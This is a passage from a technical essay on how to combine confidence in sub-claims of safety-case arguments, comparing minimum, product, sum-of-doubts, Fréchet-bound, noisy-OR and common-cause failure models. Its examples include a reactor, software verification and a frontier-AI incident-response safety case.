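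Hafver and colleagues accept that one uncertain claim can make the whole argument uncertain, because they think nobody should accept an argument with unresolved uncertainties. They show how to turn their rule into a probability calculation but warn against doing so, because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

The entry tests make the method strict, and taking the minimum adds no further strictness. Once twenty claims pass, the method labels them all "true", along with their conjunction. If 5% of claims that pass such tests are false, the confidence that all twenty are true could again be anything from 0 to 0.95, which three-valued logic cannot represent.

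### How common the minimum is

Published methods use the minimum less often than its reputation suggests. Of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed, five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related theories of evidence, and one uses a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway mention taking the weaker of two grades only as a hypothetical rule. They point out that it would satisfy the same desirable properties that one group of researchers had cited in favour of a more elaborate calculation. An average of the grades would satisfy them too, so these properties are not enough to determine which rule is right.

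In more recent work, Herd and colleagues carry belief, disbelief and uncertainty up the argument rather than relying on the minimum, and they attach further uncertainty to the inferences. Some uncertainty remains in the top claim even when they enter full confidence in all the evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 table of rules lists seven ways to calculate confidence in a parent claim. The minimum is not one of them and appears only in a derivation elsewhere in their report, as an upper limit on how much two sub-claims can overlap. They apply their rules to three sub-claims with confidences 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The next table gives their results for five of the rules and adds the minimum for comparison. It omits the maximum and the product of doubts, which suit sub-claims that can substitute for one another.

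| Rule | Result | Could this be the probability that all three are true? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | Yes, it is the lowest possible |
| Product | 0.612 | Yes, if the claims are independent |
| Product of conditional confidences | 0.761 | Yes, with the dependence that they assume |
| Minimum (added here) | 0.80 | Yes, it is the highest possible |
| Equally weighted average | 0.85 | No |
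| Weighted average | 0.865 | No |

The third row uses the same claims as the second, but Bloomfield and Rushby now assume that confidence in the second claim rises from 0.85 to 0.89 if the first is true, and that confidence in the third rises from 0.80 to 0.95 if the first two are true. The result is 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761, about 0.15 higher than the product of the original figures. Knowing that the claims tend to be true together is a much better reason for a figure near the minimum than the minimum rule itself.

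### An example from AI incident response

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the product and the sum of doubts to an argument about a highly capable AI model. The wider safety case concerns people who might use the model for cyberattacks. One of its claims is that, if a new type of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this:

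- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

The argument also includes a side-claim that these activities follow each other without delay. A one-day gap between detection and the start of the update could push the total past seven days even if each activity met its own limit.

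The figures are invented for illustration. Barrett and colleagues begin with confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 from the evidence, then lower them to allow for doubts about whether that evidence is relevant. Bloomfield and Rushby give the resulting confidences in the three sub-claims as 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56. From these, an assessor could report any of the following, leaving aside the side-claim about delays:

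- The minimum is 0.48.
- The product is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218.
- The doubts are 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44, which add up to 1.15, so the sum of doubts gives 0.

With the side-claim included, Barrett and colleagues get a product of 0.2. The sum of doubts holds for any relationship between the claims, and it is exact when they cannot be false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that it assumes independent claims.

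Barrett and colleagues worry about the product too, because the three activities may share a budget, a team and research findings. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product is exact in this case, because of how the sub-claims are worded. The update claim concerns what happens after the developer has detected an attack, and the removal claim concerns what happens after the update. Each figure can therefore be read as a confidence that assumes the earlier stages have succeeded. Probability theory has an exact rule for such figures, known as the chain rule:

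P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The rule can be checked by counting. Imagine 1,000 equally likely ways events could unfold after a new type of attack. The developer detects the attack in time in 480 of them. The update is on time in 81% of those 480, or about 389. The developer then removes the model on time in 56% of those 389, or about 218. The stages need not be independent, because each percentage applies only to the cases left after the previous stage. On this reading, the minimum of 0.48 is the chance that the first stage succeeds, and using it for the whole chain would assume that the other two stages always succeed afterwards.

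The assessor has to estimate the probability of each sub-claim on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. For example, the assessor should ask how likely the developer is to remove the model within a day if the same team has just detected the attack and updated the safety case on time. A team that has met those two deadlines is probably competent and well funded, so the answer should usually be higher than it would be without that condition. If the assessor leaves out the condition and multiplies the answers, the objection about shared budgets and staff still stands.

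Even an exact product may understate confidence in the parent claim. Barrett and colleagues note that a quick update would leave more time to take the model offline. If detection takes one day, the update two and removal three, removal misses its deadline but the total is six days, within the limit of seven. The confidence that the developer meets all three deadlines is 0.218, and the chance of finishing within seven days is at least as high. Arguing directly about the total time would avoid this understatement.

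Barrett and colleagues also calculate how much confidence the developer would need in each part of the argument to have 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven parts, counting the side-claims, have equal confidence, each needs 99.29% under the sum of doubts and 99.27% under the product, but only 95% under the minimum. The minimum therefore allows 5% doubt in each part instead of about 0.7%, or seven times as much. A developer who uses it could stop collecting evidence much sooner and still report 95% confidence.

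The calculation covers only a fragment of a larger safety case, so the real requirement would be higher still. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such confidence about complicated human organisations and poorly understood AI systems. They also object that every extra claim lowers the result, so a thorough case can score worse than a superficial one. Bloomfield and Rushby have suggested manual adjustments to reward smaller, better-justified steps. But extra claims lower the result mainly when assessors give each small claim the same confidence they would have given a large one. Splitting the claim about the two pumps did not lower confidence under the sum of doubts, because the doubts became smaller too. And if an extra claim reveals a doubt that was hidden in the shorter argument, confidence ought to fall.

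### What an average measures

Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend a weighted average when the sub-claims cover separate parts of the risk, such as different hazards. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. Confidence in the three sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is

0.60 × 90% + 0.30 × 95% + 0.10 × 80% = 90.5%.

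They then multiply by 99%, their confidence that the division is complete and has no overlaps, to get 89.6%.

If the parent claim needs all three sub-claims to be true, confidence in it cannot be 90.5%, because confidence that all three are true is at most 80%, the lowest of the three confidences. The doubts are 10%, 5% and 20%, which add up to 35%, so confidence that all three are true is at least 65%. If the sub-claims are independent, it is 68.4%, the product of the three confidences.

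Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Suppose one dangerous event is about to happen, with a 60% chance that it comes from the first hazard, 30% from the second and 10% from the rest. The weighted average is the chance that the plant controls that event. The range from 65% to 80% applies to the claim that the plant can control all the hazards. Over decades of operation, a plant may well face every one of them.

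Even if confidence in the third sub-claim fell to zero, the weighted average would still be 82.5%. The average could help estimate how much of the total risk the safety measures deal with, or decide where to spend money. It cannot support the parent claim, "the plant controls every listed hazard", so the operator would have to reword that claim to use the average.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use an average where the sub-claims don't divide up a risk. In their software-testing example, the argument requires a correct specification (99% confidence), a correct oracle (92%) and successful tests (97%). They average these to get 96% confidence that the software is correct. This is higher than their confidence in the oracle, even though the argument fails if the oracle is wrong. They acknowledge that the average ignores the complicated dependencies between these claims, and use the Bayesian network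 to model them.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway constructed several cases that show how averages can mislead. They extended an example from Ayoub and colleagues, whose method scores each claim for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, to 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the top claim had a sufficiency of 0.801. They then changed the evidence for one hazard, giving it a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.90. That hazard was probably out of control, but averaging it with the other twenty lowered the top claim's sufficiency only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method. They warn that analysts might use such a result to justify not investigating the bad evidence.

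The minimum does well on this test because it would drop to 0.05 and direct attention to the right hazard. The product and the sum of doubts would also give very low confidence. Unlike an average, all three rules treat one false sub-claim as enough to defeat the conclusion, which is correct when every sub-claim must hold.

Graydon and Holloway next merged nineteen of the well-controlled hazards into one, leaving three hazards. They report that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079, although the plant and the evidence were the same. The 0.079 appears to be a slip. The three remaining scores are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.815, which average 0.555, and dividing their total by 21 instead of 3 gives 0.079. Even with the corrected figure, the result depends on how the analyst groups the hazards. But 0.555 would probably pass the method's informal test, which compares sufficiency with uncertainty, so the example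 doesn't turn an acceptable argument into an unacceptable one, contrary to their claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler version of the objection. Two sub-claims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. Replacing the stronger one with ten smaller sub-claims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally and because confidence should change when the division does. They argue that if a test campaign were split into ten parts, each part would justify less confidence than the whole campaign.

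This reply works only if each part of the campaign has to support the original claim by itself. If the ten new claims are pieces of the old one, confidence in each must be at least 95%, because the old claim cannot be true unless every piece is. A better answer is to keep the original claim's weight at half the total and divide it among the ten pieces, giving each 5%. The average then stays at 72.5%, however finely the writer divides the claim. If all claims were weighted equally, a writer could raise the average by dividing the claim.

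Another counterexample concerns the hazard list. In a method by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, 85% confidence that the list is complete leads to 89.460% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, and the result became 89.996%. When they lowered confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result was still 86.404%. It is hard to believe that an assessor who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would be 86% confident in the system.

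Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this problem by multiplying the confidence in the combined sub-claims by the confidence in the side-claim. If confidence in the combined sub-claims is 90%, then 85% confidence in the hazard list gives 76.5% for the parent claim, 99.9% gives 89.9%, and 0.1% gives 0.09%. Taking the minimum also gives a low result when confidence in the list is very low, but it gives the same result for a list at 90% as for a perfect list, because the combined sub-claims already limit the result to 90%.

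Their main reply is that, in Assurance 2.0, assessors check that an argument is sound before calculating confidence in it. Assessors would reject a claim with 5% confidence, or a hazard list that was almost certainly incomplete, so most of the counterexamples could never reach the calculation.

This deals with sub-claims that are probably false, but not with those that are merely weaker than the rest. Suppose a step has nineteen sub-claims at 0.99 and one at 0.80, and the assessors have accepted all twenty as true. The average is 0.98, but the doubts add up to 0.39, so the probability that all twenty are true is between 0.61 and 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby say that calculating confidence reveals such weakly supported claims. An assessor will notice the 0.80 when reading the individual figures, but not when reading only the average.

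Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks, because both are sensitive to weak sub-claims and to large numbers of sub-claims. Graydon and Holloway had criticised Cyra and Górski's method because one slightly weaker sub-claim could sharply reduce the result. Some of that sensitivity is correct when all the sub-claims must hold. An assessor who doesn't know how the doubts are related can report the whole range, 0.61 to 0.80, and name the sub-claim at 0.80 as the first to investigate.

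## Combining alternatives when one is enough: maximum, product of doubts and the independence condition

The over-pressure claim in the reactor argument still has no confidence figure. It is true if either the electronic trip or the relief valve controls over-pressure. The assessor has confidence 0.90 that the trip does and 0.85 that the valve does. As with a conjunction, these two figures only narrow the confidence in the over-pressure claim to a range. Where it falls in that range depends on how the two sub-claims are related.

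### The Fréchet bounds for "or"

If the trip works, the over-pressure claim is true whatever the valve does. Confidence in the claim therefore cannot be lower than 0.90, the higher of the two figures. To find the upper limit, the assessor adds the two confidences and subtracts the overlap, because the sum counts the cases where both devices work twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The overlap cannot be negative, so the result is at most the sum of the confidences, or 1 if they add up to more than 1, as they do here. For n claims,

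max(c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ confidence in the disjunction ≤ min(1, c₁ + … + cₙ).

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, credit Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that no tighter limits are possible without some information about how the claims are related. For the reactor, confidence in the over-pressure claim could be anything from 0.90 to 1.

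The maximum is at the bottom of this range, so an assessor who reports it claims no more than the figures guarantee. For a conjunction, however, the minimum is at the top of the range.

Both rules follow from a single assumption. Ferson and colleagues draw two events, with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, as areas inside a square. They can move the areas but not resize them. The table shows three positions.

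| How the events are related | Both occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller area lies inside the larger | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Independent | 0.064 | 0.446 |
| The areas don't touch | 0 | 0.51 |

The first row shows complete positive dependence, where the more probable event occurs whenever the less probable one does. The probability of "and" is then the minimum of the two events' probabilities, and the probability of "or" is the maximum. By the formula above, the "and" and "or" probabilities in each row add up to 0.51. Any relationship that makes "both" more likely therefore makes "at least one" less likely by the same amount, and this effect is largest under complete positive dependence.

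So an assessor who uses the minimum and the maximum throughout a safety case is consistent, but not always cautious. In the reactor argument, leaving aside the independence side-claim for now, the maximum gives 0.90 for over-pressure. The minimum of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.90 then gives 0.90 for the top claim, which is the highest figure the argument can support. To get a figure that holds however the sub-claims are related, the assessor has to use the maximum in the lower step and the sum of doubts in the upper one. The doubts of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.10 add up to 0.28, which leaves 0.72 for the top claim.

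Like the minimum, the maximum is practical because it works on ordered grades, so alternatives graded "high" and "medium" combine to give "high". But it gives no credit for a second alternative that is no better than the first. Two devices graded "medium" still give "medium", and so would ten. An operator who bought the second device to be more confident will want a rule that can distinguish two devices from one.

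### The product of doubts

Both device claims have to be false for the lower step to lose all its support. If they are independent, the probability of this is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, which leaves confidence of 0.985 in the over-pressure claim. With n independent alternatives,

doubt in the disjunction = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ.

Bloomfield and Rushby derive the same rule by adding the two probabilities and subtracting the overlap, which is the probability that both work. If the valve works in 85% of all cases and is independent of the trip, it also works in 85% of the cases where the trip works. The overlap is then 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the probability that at least one works is 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.765 = 0.985.

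The product of doubts can give a confidence far above the maximum. The three sub-claims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 gave 0.612 under the product of confidences. They give 0.90 under the maximum and 0.997 under the product of doubts.

The assumption of independence matters much more in a disjunctive step than in a conjunctive step with a few small doubts, where using the sum of doubts instead made little difference. The reactor's doubt about over-pressure is 0.015 if the devices are independent and 0.10 if the valve works only when the trip does, nearly seven times as much. This ratio grows as the devices become more reliable. Ferson and colleagues calculate bounds for two events with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. If these are the failures of two safety devices, the chance that both fail is two in a million under independence, but without that assumption it could be as high as one in a thousand,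 which is 500 times greater.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the range with two sub-claims that each have confidence 49%:

- If they overlap completely, confidence in the parent claim is 49%.
- If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.51 × 0.51, or about 74%.
- If they are never true together, it is 98%.

The last case could arise if, for example, a fitter had at most one good valve. There is a 49% chance that it went in the left position, a 49% chance that it went in the right, and a 2% chance that there was no good valve. Confidence that at least one position has a good valve is then 98%.

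Bloomfield and Rushby take the example to show that independence is more of a worry when confidence in the sub-claims is low. That is true in percentage points, since the range here is 49 points wide, and for sub-claims at 95% and 90% it would only run from 95% to 100%. But it is misleading if one looks at the relative increase in doubt. Complete overlap roughly doubles the doubt for the weak sub-claims, from 26% to 51%, and multiplies it by ten for the strong ones, from 0.5% to 5%. Somebody deciding whether to start up a plant should care more about the relative increase.

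### When the alternatives are partly dependent

An assessor often knows whether two claims are positively or negatively dependent, but not exactly how they are related. Ferson and colleagues give narrower limits for this case. If the dependence can only be positive, confidence that at least one claim holds lies between the maximum of the two confidences and the figure given by the product of doubts. For the reactor, these limits are 0.90 and 0.985. The product of doubts then gives the most favourable answer, so the assessor should no longer treat it as the central one.

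Positive dependence is common. Ferson and colleagues mention components from one vendor, a shared history of inspection and repair, and exposure to the same fire, any of which can lead to a common-cause failure. They also give an example of negative dependence. If one of two safety systems always responds first to a particular kind of event, it wears while the other does not, so the two are less likely to be worn out together. For negatively dependent claims, the product of doubts is the lowest possible answer.

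A correlation coefficient can describe cases in between. It is 0 when two events are independent and rises as they tend to occur together. One formula that Ferson and colleagues discuss, from a 1995 paper by Lucas, gives the probability that both of two failures occur as

d₁d₂ + r√(d₁(1 − d₁)d₂(1 − d₂)),

where r is the correlation. With the reactor's doubts of 0.10 and 0.15, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the doubt about over-pressure from 0.015 to 0.036. A fairly weak link between the devices more than doubles it.

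In the formula, r can reach 1 only if the two doubts are equal. For the reactor it can reach only about 0.79, where the combined doubt is 0.10 and the maximum applies. An assessor who entered 1 would get a doubt of 0.122, which is impossible because it exceeds the doubt about the trip alone. The same correlation can also give different results under different formulas. For Ferson and colleagues' events, with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, a correlation of 0.2 gives a 0.101 chance of both under Lucas's formula and 0.0695 under the Frank model. It's hard to see how an assessor could know which of these fits a trip and a valve. It is more sensible to try several values of r and see whether the decision changes than to defend one value.

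Bloomfield and Rushby's method also covers complete positive dependence, which they call "containment". They draw each sub-claim as an area covering some of the ways the parent claim might be false. In a containment argument, one area lies wholly inside the other. For example, an inspector examines every weld on a vessel and later re-examines ten of them using the same method. The second inspection addresses no doubt that the first didn't, so confidence in the parent claim equals confidence in the full inspection, which is the maximum of the two.

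If the assessor had confidence 0.95 in the larger sub-claim and 0.90 in the one inside it, the product of doubts would give 0.995, but the right answer is the maximum, 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby check that the maximum is right by a second method, which they adapt from Ayoub and colleagues. They divide the parent claim's possible failures into those the smaller sub-claim might cover and the rest, then add up what is covered in each part. With these figures, the smaller sub-claim covers 0.90 and the larger one covers a further 0.05 outside it, which again gives 0.95.

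Bloomfield and Rushby see no use for containment arguments in themselves, since nobody would deliberately add a sub-claim that contributes nothing. They keep containment as a cautious limit for assessors who have two lines of argument and cannot justify independence. They suggest calculating the result under each possible relationship between the two lines, and investigating the relationship further only if the differences matter.

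### Noisy-OR

The product of doubts assumes that each alternative is enough by itself. The noisy-OR model relaxes this assumption by giving each alternative a strength. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) apply it to an algorithm supported by a set of dynamic tests and a formal proof. They are 90% confident that engineers ran and recorded the tests correctly. But no finite set of tests could cover everything the algorithm might do, so they put the strength of the link from the tests to the claim at 17%. They give the proof a link strength of 100%, because a correct proof would establish the claim, but no expert has checked it yet and they are only 50% confident in it.

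Each support fails to establish the claim with probability 1 − xᵢvᵢ, where xᵢ is confidence in the support and vᵢ is the strength of its link. If the supports work independently, the formula is

confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × … × (1 − xₙvₙ).

The remaining term, k, is called the leak. It is the chance that the claim is true for some reason outside the listed supports. With no leak, the algorithm's confidence is

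1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1) = 1 − 0.847 × 0.50 = 0.58.

When every link has full strength and there is no leak, noisy-OR reduces to the product of doubts. For the algorithm, that would give 1 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95. Nearly all of the difference between 0.58 and 0.95 would come from treating well-run tests as proof that the algorithm is correct. Before multiplying doubts, an assessor has to check that each figure is confidence in something sufficient for the parent claim, not just confidence that some work was done properly.

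Hobbs and colleagues use the model to decide where to direct effort. Raising confidence in the tests from 90% to 100% would increase the result only from 0.58 to 0.585. Raising confidence in the proof from 50% to 60% would increase it to 0.66, so they recommend working on the proof.

The leak needs more thought than it usually gets. Noisy-OR suits causes and effects. In Hobbs and colleagues' illustration, a patient is in danger if a nurse gives the wrong drug or the wrong dose, though neither always causes harm. An unsterilised needle could also cause harm, and the leak covers causes like this that the model doesn't list. A working relief valve likewise causes the pressure to fall, but a proof doesn't cause an algorithm to be correct. If the proof is faulty and the tests are uninformative, the algorithm may well be correct anyway, yet a leak of zero treats it as certainly wrong. An assessor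 who wants the probability that the algorithm is correct has to estimate how likely it is to be correct without either support. With the leak at zero, the 0.58 is better read as the probability that at least one support establishes the claim.

Graydon and Holloway reviewed an earlier proposal by Hobbs and Lloyd, who also suggested noisy-OR for assurance arguments. They reproduced the proposal's example and found no counterexample, but they also found no empirical test of whether the method gives trustworthy results.

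The formula still multiplies, so it needs independence as much as the product of doubts does, and a tree diagram is little help in checking for it. Hobbs and colleagues became interested in the problem when a piece of test equipment was found to have been out of calibration after a safety case had already been issued. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, in branches of the argument that no line connected. They wrote a program that searches a safety case for people and equipment shared by several items of evidence, and ran it on a railway safety case with 42 items of evidence. The program flagged a reviewer who had approved a 29-page report within three hours of receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 68%.

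### Testing and static analysis

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of two supports for one claim concerns software that should contain no unreachable code. Such code includes debugging routines that are switched off in operation but that a fault might switch back on. In the example, testing has fallen a little short of the intended coverage, so the developers keep the tests and add static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. Because the two methods work so differently, one may well succeed where the other has failed.

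The assessor is 95% confident that testing ensures there is no unreachable code, and 90% confident that static analysis does. The doubts are 5% and 10%, and their product is 0.5%, so confidence in the parent claim is 99.5%. The assessor is also 90% confident in the step's side-claim that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%.

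Adding static analysis has lowered the result by more than five percentage points from the 95% that testing alone gave, even though the extra work revealed no problems. Their comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low therefore understates the effect. With this rule, static analysis raises the result above 95% only if confidence in the side-claim is above about 95.5%.

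If either testing or static analysis is enough for the parent claim, the lower Fréchet bound is 95% however the two methods depend on each other, so 89.5% is too low. Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams lead to the same conclusion, because the area that the two methods cover together cannot be smaller than the area that testing covers by itself.

The 99.5% makes sense only if one method can support the parent claim when the other has failed, so the lower figure can't be defended by saying that the step isn't disjunctive. If the parent claim needed both sub-claims to be true, confidence in it could be no more than 90%, and the 99.5% would be wrong even before any multiplication. Bloomfield and Rushby do say that the parent claim follows logically only when assessors have judged both sub-claims sound, but they acknowledge that calculating confidence from the combined area departs from the usual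 treatment of "and".

The trouble lies in the multiplication. Multiplying by 90% gives the parent claim no confidence at all in the remaining 10% of cases, where the methods are not independent. Yet testing still supports the claim in those cases. A better calculation falls back on testing when independence fails:

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

This calculation is not from Bloomfield and Rushby, but they use a formula similar in form for the risk from a system whose safety argument might be wrong. They multiply the risk if the argument is correct by the probability that it is correct, then add the risk without the argument multiplied by the probability that it is incorrect. The table compares the two approaches.

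| Confidence in independence | Multiplying by the side-claim | Falling back on testing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 89.55% | 99.05% |
| 50% | 49.75% | 97.25% |
| 0% | 0% | 95% |

An assessor who is certain that the methods are not independent should go back to the 95% that testing alone gave, but multiplication gives zero.

The fallback calculation assumes that testing is enough for the parent claim without independence, and that confidence in testing is 95% whether or not the methods are independent. It gives static analysis no credit when they aren't. The assumption about the 95% could fail. Perhaps independence is in doubt because both methods may rely on the same faulty list of program entry points, in which case the test results would be less convincing too. Suppose confidence in testing would drop to 80% if the methods were not independent. For the overall figure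 to be 95%, it must then be about 96.7% when they are. If confidence in static analysis is 90% in that case, the result is

0.9 × (1 − 0.033 × 0.10) + 0.1 × 80% = 97.7%.

The second method is now worth less than three points instead of four, but the result is still above 95%, as the bound requires.

### Which side-claims should multiply the result

The side-claim in this example's diagram is a question, "are these enough?", which is broader than independence. For example, the testers and the analysis tool might both have looked only at the source code, and the compiler might have introduced unreachable code afterwards. Neither method would then establish anything about the program that runs. If the side-claim is meant to exclude problems like this, the parent claim does need it, and multiplying is right.

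The test that classified the steps also shows which side-claims the parent claim needs.

| Side-claim | If it is false, does one sub-claim still carry the parent claim? | How it enters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The trip and the valve don't obstruct each other | No, because both may be sound and the vessel may still burst | Multiplies the whole result |
| Testers measured coverage on the code that runs, not on the source code | Yes, static analysis may still carry it | Multiplies confidence in testing only |
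| The trip and the valve are independent | Yes, either device may still carry it | Multiplies only the gain from having two |

The second row matters because authors tend to attach side-claims to the whole step. If confidence in the coverage condition is 90%, confidence in testing falls from 95% to 85.5%. Adding static analysis at 90% raises confidence in the parent claim to 98.6%, provided the two are independent. Applying the coverage condition's 90% to the whole step would give 89.6%, because it would discount static analysis for a fault that affects only the tests.

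For a step with two or more alternatives, the calculation is

confidence = n × [s × p + (1 − s) × m],

where n is confidence in the side-claims that the parent needs, s is confidence in independence, p is the result from the product of doubts and m is the maximum. Where s is unknown, setting it to zero leaves the maximum, which is the safe choice. An assessor who has no grounds for independence can still credit the better alternative in full.

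In the reactor argument, confidence in independence is 0.95. If the devices don't obstruct each other, the over-pressure claim gets

0.95 × 0.985 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.981.

Plain multiplication would give 0.936, which is too low by 0.045 because it omits the confidence the trip still provides when independence fails. This error would be easy to miss because 0.936 is still above 0.90. With 0.981 for over-pressure, confidence in the top claim is 0.80 by the sum of doubts and 0.81 by the product, compared with 0.72 and 0.745 for a plant with only the trip. Taking the minimum gives 0.90 for both plants.

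### Choosing the highest of several estimates

The maximum is a safe lower bound when each confidence figure is right. Real figures are estimates, some too high and some too low, so an assessor who picks the highest is more likely to pick one that is too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. In their simplest case, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

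The effect shrinks when one option is much better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in their original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the average disappointment falls to 0.07. An analyst can therefore pick the best option and still misestimate its value.

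The same thing happens with confidence. Suppose two legs support a claim, and a thorough review would give each a confidence of 0.90. An assessor with less time arrives at either 0.85 or 0.95 for each leg, with equal chances and independent errors. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is 0.95 three times out of four, so the maximum averages

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.925.

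Doubt that should be 0.10 has become 0.075. With four such legs the average is 0.944, and each added leg brings it closer to 0.95, even if all the legs repeat the same argument and the evidence for the claim has not improved.

How much this bias matters depends on how the legs are related. If they are independent, confidence in the parent claim should be 0.99, and a maximum of 0.925 is still well below it. If they overlap completely, confidence should be 0.90, so the maximum is too high in the very case the assessor chose it to guard against.

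One remedy is to adjust each estimate before comparing them. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one that he and his colleagues published a year later, working independently, both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats the options as members of a group and pulls each estimate towards the group's average, moving the least reliable estimates furthest. Using it requires some idea of how large the errors are, which assessors of a safety case seldom have. A simpler remedy is to choose the strongest leg and then have someone who hasn't seen the first figures reassess it. The new estimate played no part in the choice, so it is as likely to be too low as too high. In the example it would average 0.90.

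## Redundant channels and the failures they share

So far, the reactor argument has treated "the electronic trip controls over-pressure" as either true or false. No device works every time, so a real safety case would make a claim such as "the trip fails on at most one demand in a thousand". A demand is an occasion when the pressure rises and a protective device has to act. The assessor's confidence in this claim is separate from the failure rate it states, as it was for the relief valve earlier.

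In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call uncertainty about the next demand aleatory and uncertainty about the failure rate epistemic. Tossing a biased coin many times reduces the epistemic uncertainty about its bias, but the aleatory uncertainty about the next toss remains.

Claims about two channels can be wrong together even when the channels fail independently. A trip and a valve might fail for unrelated reasons, but if one engineer tested both with the same faulty gauge, the claims about both could be wrong.

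### How often both channels fail

The trip and the valve form a one-out-of-two system, in which either channel can deal with a demand alone. Suppose each fails on one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001). Common-cause failures make this figure too optimistic for most real plants. A fire, a maintenance mistake, or a wrong assumption about how fast the pressure can rise could disable both devices.

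Engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that defeat both channels, and that the other failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the probability that both channels fail is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. Shared causes account for 98% of this probability, which is about fifty times what it would be if the channels were independent.

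| Share of each channel's failures that defeats both | Both fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would only reduce the 51 to 50. Halving β, perhaps by moving the valve's pipework away from the trip's cables, would reduce it to 26. But β is hard to know. Analysts usually estimate it from failure records for similar equipment or from a checklist of precautions, and neither is a very good guide to an unusual plant.

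Channels can also fail together without a single event disabling both, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of pressure rises are unusually fast, and each channel fails on 10% of these and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if the two channels fail independently on any given fast rise, both fail on 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 of all demands, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

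Littlewood and Miller's general formula, which Littlewood and Rushby cite, is

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each channel fails on a given demand. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both channels. It is negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, which is a good reason to build channels that measure different things. Nuclear plants often do this by basing one channel on temperature and another on pressure or flow.

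### The target decides the kind of step

Suppose a regulator allows the over-pressure protection to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The assessor has confidence 0.90 that the trip meets this limit by itself and 0.85 that the valve does. Provided the devices don't obstruct each other, the pair cannot fail more often than the more reliable device would alone. Either claim is therefore enough to establish the parent claim that the protection meets the limit, so the step is disjunctive. Confidence in the parent claim is at least 0.90, the larger of the two values, however the two claims are related.

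Now suppose the regulator requires at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Neither claim is enough any more, and the argument needs three things:

- The trip fails on at most one demand in 1,000.
- The valve fails on at most one demand in 1,000.
- At most 5% of either device's failures come from causes that defeat both, and the rest are independent.

Together, the three claims limit joint failures to about 51 per million demands, within the target of 100. The parent claim no longer follows if any of the three is false, so the step is conjunctive. With confidence 0.95 in the third claim, the doubts add up to 0.30, and confidence that all three hold is between 0.70 and 0.85. An assessor who still used the maximum would report 0.90, which is above the upper limit of that range.

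| Target for the pair | What the argument needs | Kind of step | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | Either device's claim | Disjunctive | At least 0.90 |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | Both claims and the limit on shared failures | Conjunctive | 0.70 to 0.85 |
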